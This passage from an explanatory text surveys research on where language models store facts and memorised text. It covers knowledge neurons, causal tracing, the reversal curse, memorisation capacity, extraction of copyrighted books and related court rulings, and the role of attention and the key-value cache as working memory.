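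1. Set one unit's activation to zero and raise it to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step, measure how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responds to a small change in the activation. The average response, multiplied by the normal activation, is the unit's score.
2. Keep the units that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. Repeat this with other wordings of the same fact, and keep only the units that most of the wordings share.

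This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of them on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. But Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the last step until the average number per fact was between two and five, so the small number is partly due to the method.

They then changed the activations of these units. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Setting units chosen only for their high activation to zero reduced the probability by just 1.5 per cent. The selected units clearly matter, but more than two thirds of the probability remained without them, whereas deleting a database record leaves nothing comparable.

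Causal tracing, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asks which of the vectors inside a model carry the information that an answer needs. It takes three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
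3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures the effect of that vector.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' contribution at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall the fact and that attention later copies it to the position of the answer.

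Tracing measures activations, though, and a vector can carry information from weights in another layer. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the restoration while holding the feed-forward contributions at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect had depended on the feed-forward layers above them. But Geva and colleagues noted in 2023 that other researchers had changed a fact by editing weights outside the places where such methods located it.

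Where a fact is held also seems to depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared families of models and confirmed that early feed-forward layers play a key role in those based on GPT. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations were more concentrated in attention. The results from 2021 and 2022 are best taken as findings about the models of that time.

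### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same methods to grammar. In BERT, the procedure of Dai and colleagues picked out one unit for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Silencing the plural unit made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that such units respond to which words tend to occur together. Silencing the units also had a weak effect, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of the model's grammatical choices. Causal tracing did not show separate places for recall and copying, either for grammar or for many facts.

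Niu and colleagues also tested an editing method that Meng and colleagues had built on their own results. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns for producing words, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

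The results on grammar show that the methods don't detect anything specific to facts. But the same layers could store both grammar and facts, so the results don't show that facts are stored elsewhere. The failed edits are harder to interpret. If the model used one stored fact to complete both "The capital of Canada is" and "Ottawa is the capital of", the failures would show that the edits had missed that fact. But a model may learn these sentences separately, in which case changing one would leave the other intact.

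### Facts learned in one direction

Independent evidence indicates that models learn the two directions separately. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on facts about fictitious celebrities. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises their finding that a model given the second half of a sentence it had learned was no more likely to produce the right first half than random words. On one test of reversed recall in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Meta's Llama scored 0 per cent.

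A database table with one column for names and another for descriptions doesn't have this problem. A program can search either column and read the other field of the matching row. If searching every row takes too long, the administrator can add an index, which lists the descriptions in order with the location of each row. Even with the index, the fact itself is stored only once.

Training a language model on the sentence about Daphne Barrington adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the description from her name. Because her name comes first in the sentence, this doesn't train the model to predict her name from the description.

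The linear associator also recalls in only one direction, from k to v. Its weights contain what is needed to recover k from v, but the network never performs the required multiplication, which uses the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. For a single stored pair, this would give Wᵀv = k(v·v). Hopfield's network can complete a pattern from either half because its connections work equally in both directions.

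Models can still answer many real questions in either direction, presumably because their training text states common facts in both orders. If so, an edit such as the one to Canada's capital changes only one of two learned associations. This weakens Niu and colleagues' argument that the edit missed the stored fact, but supports their view that a model's facts are tied to particular ways of expressing them.

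Rarer facts may appear in only one order however much text a model is trained on. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Models did much better on reversed questions when they were trained on both normal text and text with the words in reverse order but names left intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a test where Llama scored zero. A different method of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. Storing facts in weights therefore doesn't by itself rule out recall in both directions, which depends heavily on what the model is trained to predict.

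### Separating memorised text from general procedures

Models can also reproduce whole passages of their training text, and this might depend on different weights from those that support reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2, an openly documented model with seven billion weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once.

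A memorised passage has very high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights along them spoils its exact wording. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many passages. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Each of those directions has an average curvature of only 0.1, whereas a direction with a curvature of 5 for every passage has an average of 5. Directions with low average curvature are therefore those that matter to few passages.

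Merullo and colleagues approximated the curvature, because measuring it for every combination of weights would be impossible in a model of this size. For each feed-forward matrix, they recorded the incoming activations a and the gradients g at its outputs over about 20 million tokens. They averaged the outer products aaᵀ and ggᵀ and found the main directions (eigenvectors) of both averages. Pairing a direction v from the activations with a direction u from the gradients gives a component uvᵀ, which is the same size as the original matrix, and the matrix is a weighted sum of all such components. Multiplying the strengths (eigenvalues) of the two directions gives an estimate of the component's curvature. Unlike the outer products in a linear associator, these components don't correspond to single memories.

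In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers kept the most curved components, up to 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages exactly for 48 tokens. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

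| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from parametric knowledge | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 3–16% |

Recalling a fact from the weights thus proved more fragile than reading it in a supplied text. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest cities of countries, a common kind of fact, but fell by 78 per cent of its original level for the chief executives of companies. Common facts may rely more on directions that many texts share, although the study had only a rough proxy for how common each kind was.

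The separation is far from complete. In one layer, the less curved half of the directions responded only 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler method, which shrinks a matrix to its strongest components without measuring curvature, suppressed memorised text about as well in the seven-billion-weight model, though less well in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have permanently erased anything, and expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

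The damage to arithmetic was oddly specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or precise machinery for calculation that it rarely uses for other text. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

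## How much can the weights hold, and do they contain the training text?

Unlike a database, a language model has no records to count, so researchers infer how much its weights hold from how well it predicts text it saw in training. They express the result in bits, the unit also used for the perceptron's capacity of two bits per weight.

### Counting bits with random strings

A model can predict a text well without having memorised it. If it has learned arithmetic, it may produce all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random strings. These contain no rules to learn, so a model can only predict them from memory.

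Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, it takes 11 bits to specify a token and 704 to specify a string. A trained model can shorten this description, because the best code based on a model's predictions uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. An untrained model gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, so the code still needs 11 bits per token. If training has raised the probability of the correct token to 1/4, the code needs only 2 bits, and the weights must hold the other 9. Adding up these savings over the whole dataset gives the number of bits the model has memorised.

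Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but with larger sets the total amount memorised stopped rising. The researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the information in about 36,000 strings. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

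These models stored each weight as a 16-bit number. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, the average capacity rose by only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits in a memory chip would double its capacity. In a network, changing the last digits of a weight hardly alters the predictions, which is presumably why most of the added bits store nothing.

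The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. It was also measured on small models, under conditions that made memorization easier. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each, so a model learning 36,000 strings saw each one more than 50,000 times. Applying the figure to a model with billions of parameters, which sees most of its text only a few times, is an extrapolation.

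### Facts instead of random strings

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier arrived at about 2 bits per parameter by training models on invented facts and counting the information in those the models could recall. Their figure counts only the facts, although the model uses the same weights to learn the wording of the sentences and how to get from a name to the right attribute. For example, if a university could have been founded in any of about 500 years, its founding year counts as about 9 bits, however long the sentence that states it. In the random strings used to get the figure of 3.6, every token counts. Part of the gap may also come from how often each model saw its data. The figure of 2 bits is therefore the better guide to how many facts a model can recall, while 3.6 is the better guide to how much information of any kind it can hold.

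Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found the 2-bit figure when they varied computation separately from storage. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, they built models that pass their vectors through the same stack of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. In controlled tests, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining several facts to reach an answer. On most benchmarks, looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion. So a designer can increase a network's computation without increasing its storage, although the same weights are used for both.

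If facts need space that better design can't reduce, the number of facts a model knows should roughly indicate its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used this idea to estimate the size of commercial models whose developers don't disclose it. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with answers that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. He tested them on 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by roughly the same amount, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores.

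The estimates are coarse. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, he came within a factor of two for 72 per cent of them. His 90 per cent interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of one trillion parameters it runs from about 330 billion to three trillion. Models that refuse to answer look smaller than they are, and models that had learned from less text presumably would too. To remove ambiguous questions, Li also dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This favours questions that fit the expected trend, so the fit probably looks somewhat better than it should.

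Li also found that in models that use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use, as one would expect if facts take up space in weights that most inputs never use. Newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. Li concludes that developers can compress skills but not facts.

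### What happens when the room runs out

Much of real text is predictable, unlike random strings, so Morris and colleagues needed to subtract the information that any good model of English would have. They did this by comparing each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model's predictions compress a passage to 200 bits and the smaller model's compress it to 150, the smaller model contains 50 bits about that passage in particular. Morris and colleagues call this unintended memorisation, and count the rest of the model's information about the text as generalisation.

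Morris and colleagues trained models on sets of web passages of increasing size, after removing all duplicates. The models memorised more as the set grew, until they reached capacity. As the set approached capacity, their predictions of unseen text got worse. Once the set exceeded capacity, the number of bits specific to individual passages fell, and predictions of unseen text improved rapidly. Researchers had seen this pattern before and named it double descent. One theory, according to Morris and colleagues, is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to share information between them, and this sharing produces general rules.

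The same change showed up when the models had to continue a passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets reproduced every passage. Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so their successes came from good prediction rather than memory.

Current models are far beyond that point. Eight billion parameters at 3.6 bits each hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Even if the model had used all its capacity to store training text, it could have kept only a tiny part of it. Morris and colleagues' results imply that nobody could tell from how well such a model predicts a typical passage whether the passage was in its training data.

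### Whole books in a small average

With an average of 0.002 bits per token, the model can still store a few passages in full if it stores nothing specific about most of the others. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which take up about 2.2 million bits without any compression. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them would take about 600,000 parameters, or less than one hundred-thousandth of a model with 70 billion. The actual number should be lower, because a model that can already predict much of English text only has to store what it couldn't have predicted.

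Which passages a model keeps is a question for experiment. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. All of the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. For each book, the researchers worked as follows:

1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens and give the model the first 50.
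2. Read off the probability that the model gives to each of the next 50 tokens, and multiply these probabilities. The result is the chance that the model reproduces the second half exactly.
3. Count the passage as extracted if this chance is at least 0.1 per cent.
4. Move ten characters further into the book and repeat.

The threshold of one chance in a thousand is strict, because every token has to be right. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time. To reach the threshold, it has to average about 87 per cent per token, and ordinary prose is far less predictable than that.

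Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, had memorised about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table compares two other books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model has at least a 1 per cent or at least a 50 per cent chance of reproducing.

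| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, but the newer one was trained on far more text, so it had less capacity per token. It still memorised much more of *Harry Potter*. Average capacity therefore doesn't predict how much of a particular book a model memorises. Repetition in the training text probably matters more, and websites quote popular books at length. However, Cooper and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood.

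Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and, using a deterministic procedure, got back a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The tests on separate passages couldn't show this, because each one gave the model 50 correct tokens to start from.

To check that their method doesn't count lucky guesses as memory, they also tested Llama models on four books published after training ended. In the one book they report in detail, no passage had even a 10⁻¹³ per cent chance of being reproduced, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which it could have learned elsewhere.

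Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*, and both Llama models in the table had memorised less than 2 per cent of each one. The sample also overstates how common memorisation is, because Cooper and colleagues drew only half of it at random and chose many popular titles for the rest. Whether the weights contain the training text depends on the text and the model.

### Two courts, two answers

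The question matters for copyright. If a model contains a copy of a protected work, its developer may infringe copyright by keeping or distributing the model, whatever users do with it. Two European courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were. The answers contained changes, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable. The Regional Court, or Landgericht (LG), found for GEMA on most points. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), reasons in these steps:

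1. The lyrics are in the model. They are too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.
2. German law counts as a copy any physical fixing of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, even indirectly through a device. The lyrics are fixed in the parameters, and a chatbot can display them.
3. It makes no difference that the parameters express only probabilities. An MP3 file also discards much of the original recording, and it is still a copy.
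4. Nobody has to identify a separate set of data that contains the lyrics. In some JPEG images, too, the information about the picture is scattered through the file.
5. The legal exception for text and data mining covers copies that a developer makes to prepare the training data. It doesn't cover copies that remain in the model.

OpenAI had argued that its models store no training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. The court held that how this is described doesn't matter if the lyrics can be reproduced from the model. For copyright purposes, then, a text can be in the weights even if it has no specific location there.

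OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. To show that users can do this, it presented a riddle with thirteen small tasks, including a synonym for "without breath" and the product of 6 and 6, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. Morris and colleagues similarly object to treating output as proof of memorisation, since a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string. The riddle is such a prompt, because it contains nearly all the information in the lines it yields. But a question that gives only a song's title contains hardly any of the lyrics, so the rest has to come from the weights. The court reached the same conclusion less mathematically, finding the riddle far removed from GEMA's simple questions.

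*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post critical of the judgment, argues that the ability to reproduce a work doesn't prove that the model stores it in a relevant sense, and cites the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure is weak support, because a lyric of 2,000 characters takes up 16,000 bits uncompressed, the capacity of about 4,400 parameters, and large models have billions. The post is more convincing when it questions whether a few reproduced lines make the whole model a copy, a legal question that measuring capacity can't settle.

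The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued its developer, Stability AI, for training the model on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence suggested that the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, explaining that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question (Mondaq, *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*). Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, under which it is unlawful to import an "infringing copy", even one made abroad. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

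Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. She found that Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. Training on images was therefore not enough to make the weights a copy of them.

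The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both depended on whether the model contained the work. The Munich court had nine specific texts that the model reproduced on request, whereas Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs before the London court ruled. One model may well contain a much-repeated song while another retains nothing recognisable of a particular photograph. Two works in a single model can differ in the same way, as Cooper and colleagues found with *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. They note that such differences make it harder for authors to sue as a group. Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff against Meta in the United States, where the court ruled for Meta without examining whether weights are copies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

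Neither European judgment is final. HLC's overview, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists that case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a new and important point on which reasonable lawyers may differ (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If Getty wins on that point, a model could infringe copyright in the United Kingdom even if no photograph can be recovered from its weights.

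## Does a language model also have a memory it can read and write?

The networks of the 1980s had no lasting memory apart from their weights. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not explain human thought. In their view, thinking needs structured symbols that a system can store, take apart and recombine, much as a von Neumann computer does with the expressions in its memory. They argued that a network either lacks such symbols or, if it is built to have them, merely implements a symbolic machine. The argument is worth reopening because transformers have a second memory, a record of the current text that grows with every token.

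### Symbols with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A", so a single rule covers every such expression, however long. The second machine is a network with one unit for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection through which the first unit excites the second. The unit for "A and B" has no parts, even though its label does, so the network needs another connection to infer C from "C and D". They argued that the same problem arises if a pattern over many units replaces the single unit, unless parts of the pattern stand for A and B.

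The same difficulty arises in representing who did what to whom. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same six features would also represent "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". A designer could add one feature for each combination, such as "John as the lover of Mary", but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote an estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

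They had two main reasons for thinking that people do have structured symbols. One is systematicity, which means that anybody who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This follows if people build both thoughts from the same parts, but if each thought has its own unit, somebody could have one without the other. Some critics suggested that evolution might have supplied matching sets of units. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, accepts that this is possible for an insect-like creature with four thoughts about warm and cold food and water, but not for people, who have vast numbers of thoughts that differ from person to person.

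The other reason is that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and can handle harder ones with pencil and paper. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes a tape, is similar because a longer tape gives it more memory without changing its rules. But adding units to a network changes its connections, and therefore how it computes. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a connectionist network cannot have an expandable memory.

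Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an engineer could build a symbolic computer out of units and weights. Katz and colleagues later built one with their network that stores programs in its weights. It imitates a machine with a read-write head that moves along numbered memory locations, and it writes a symbol to memory by quickly changing some weights while the program runs. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, such a network would show what a symbolic mind is made of, but the theory of how it thinks would still be about symbols.

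### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposes a way to represent structures in a network without copying a symbolic computer. Each role, such as lover or beloved, and each possible filler, such as John or Mary, has its own pattern of activity. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one pattern by every entry of the other, which gives their tensor product. It then adds up the tensor products for all the bindings. This is the linear associator's storage rule, with roles as keys and fillers as values. But the sums are activations instead of weights, so the network can form a new structure without training.

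Take these patterns:

lover = (0.6, 0.8), beloved = (0.8, −0.6)

John = (5, 10), Mary = (10, −5)

Binding John to lover gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and binding Mary to beloved gives one with rows (8, −6) and (−4, 3). Their sum, which represents "John loves Mary", has rows (11, −2) and (2, 11). To find the lover, the network multiplies this matrix by the lover pattern and gets (5, 10), the pattern for John. Multiplying by the beloved pattern gives (10, −5), the pattern for Mary. The matrix for "Mary loves John" has rows (10, 5) and (5, −10), so the network represents the two sentences differently.

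A bound structure can itself fill a role. The network can bind "John loves Mary" to the role of first clause and "Bill hates Sally" to the role of second clause, so it doesn't confuse who loves whom with who hates whom. But each level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed. If every role and filler has 100 entries, a simple binding takes 10,000 units, and binding the result to another role takes a million. Smolensky showed that a network of fixed size can also hold structures too large for it to store exactly, though recall gradually becomes less accurate.

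He didn't accept that this was mere implementation. He thought a network that only implemented symbolic rules would be just as brittle as symbolic AI. He wanted a network to process the whole pattern in parallel, with the symbolic description as a useful approximation of what happens.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that the solution doesn't work. When a symbolic machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and its rules can act on that part. In the example above, John's pattern (5, 10) appears nowhere among the activations 11, −2, 2 and 11. An observer can calculate it, but on their view only the activations present can cause anything. They also argued that a network with tensor products can be systematic but doesn't have to be, whereas a theory of the mind should explain why thought is systematic as a matter of scientific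 law.

The first point seems weak, because a single layer of weights can extract John's pattern, which then affects whatever comes next. The second is harder to answer, but it also applies to symbolic machines. A programmer can easily give a conventional computer a phrase book of whole sentences that contains "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

The philosophers disagreed. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argues that tensor products explain systematicity without a classical architecture. Lormand thinks that tensor products have syntactic parts and amount to a new kind of symbolic system. If he is right, Smolensky faces the second horn of the dilemma in *Systematicity redux*, which is that a network that explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought offers no alternative to one. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several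 networks that were supposed to meet the challenge, and says that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them did.

### Attention as a soft lookup

Attention also stores pairs of keys and values, but it doesn't add them into one matrix. For a query q, and the keys and values at the n positions so far, one attention head outputs

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

where the share sᵢ is exp(q·kᵢ/√d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all n keys. Here exp is the exponential function and d is the number of entries in a key. The linear associator's recall formula is the same, except that it uses the dot products directly in place of the shares.

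The exponential makes the best match count far more than the others. In the linear associator with three stored pairs, k₁ returned (3, 3) instead of (2, 4), because its dot products with the three keys were 1, 0 and 0.5. If an attention head holds the same pairs and its scores are ten times as large (10, 0 and 5), the shares are 99.3 per cent, almost zero and 0.7 per cent, and the head returns (2.00, 3.96).

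Attention always returns a mixture of entries, whereas a lookup by address returns exactly one, however large the memory is. As the memory grows, it becomes harder to keep the other entries from diluting the matching one. If one key scores 10 and 1,000 others score 0, the matching value gets 96 per cent of the total weight. With 100,000 others, it gets only 18 per cent, unless the model produces a larger gap between the scores.

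In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention is also a step of recall in a modernised Hopfield network. Their units can take any value, and a new energy function replaces Hopfield's. The network updates its state x by

x ← X softmax(βXᵀx)

where the columns of the matrix X are the stored patterns, softmax turns scores into shares, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. With x as the query and β = 1/√d, this is the attention formula for the case in which every key is its own value. If the patterns are different enough from one another, one update usually gets very close to the right one. A transformer layer does only one.

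The number of patterns that a modern Hopfield network can retrieve grows exponentially with the number of units, whereas Hopfield's original network could retrieve at most 0.138 patterns per unit. The modern network keeps each pattern in its own column, so its storage grows with every pattern, while the original adds all its patterns into a matrix of fixed size. The higher capacity therefore doesn't mean that each stored number holds vastly more information. Like a computer memory, the modern network avoids interference in storage by giving each item its own place, but it retrieves items by similarity.

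### The key-value cache

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. For each new token, every attention layer adds one key and one value per head to the end of the cache, then compares the token's query with all the keys there.

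The model reads from the cache and writes to it, but it cannot overwrite an entry. If a character in a story puts her keys in a drawer and later moves them to a coat pocket, entries for both events stay in the cache, and the model has to give more weight to the later ones.

The cache uses far more memory than the text itself needs. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and for every token each layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each, even though 17 bits are enough to identify the token. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights. Unlike the weights, which can keep almost none of the training text word for word, the cache has a separate entry for every token of the current text.

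A separate entry doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a model can't always use the information visible to it. Several evaluations found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long context. The survey also distinguishes this contextual memory from parametric memory by how long it lasts. A conversation normally leaves the weights unchanged, while the cache lasts only until the software discards it. Chatbots that seem to remember earlier conversations usually save notes as text and put them into the context of later ones, much as other systems insert retrieved documents.

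### Keeping track of who has what

Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem with John, Mary, Bill and Sally comes up in nearly every prompt. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied it in 2023 in Pythia and Llama language models. In a typical prompt, they stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Alice lives in. To answer, the model has to connect Alice with France and recall from its weights that France's capital is Paris.

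Feng and Steinhardt found that the models attach matching labels to things that belong together, and called these labels binding IDs. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" each contain an extra component that marks them as the first pair, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain components that mark them as the second. When the question mentions Alice, attention can use her label to find the country with the matching label.

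They tested the idea by changing activations. They estimated the difference between the first and second labels, then added it to one person's vectors and subtracted it from the other's. The models then answered as if Alice and Bob had exchanged countries. Moving the vectors to other positions in the prompt had little effect, so the models weren't simply pairing names with nearby countries. Labels taken from one task also worked in others, as one would expect of a general method for binding.

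The models add a label, learned in training, to a vector, whereas Smolensky multiplied role and filler. Addition wouldn't work if all the vectors were then summed together, because the sum wouldn't show which label belonged to which name. It works in a transformer because the architecture includes a cache that keeps the vector at each position separate.

Later experiments suggest that the labels largely record order. In 2024 Qin Dai and colleagues found directions in the activations that encode whether a pair came first, second or third. Changing a vector along these directions made a model answer with a different pair's attribute. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported in 2025 that this signal becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle of longer lists. The models then also rely on the content of the paired word and on more direct pointers to the answer. Unlike a computer's pointers, which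 are equally exact for every item, these labels overlap and become easier to confuse as the list grows.

### What written steps add

A transformer can also write to its memory by producing text for its own later use. This lets it take more computational steps in sequence, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and a layer can read only what the same layer at earlier positions had available. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token that the model writes. A model with 80 layers can therefore take at most 80 sequential steps before producing a token, but it can take 80,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens.

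Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. To work out the final order, a language model that can't write notes has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes down the order after each swap, each step needs only the last line and the next swap. For example, it writes CBADE after the first and third cups of ABCDE change places. The model can then track more swaps by writing more lines, without needing more layers.

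William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers whose number of layers is fixed and whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If such a transformer answers at once, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of threshold gates, which are much like perceptrons. Tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is outside TC⁰, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most specialists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

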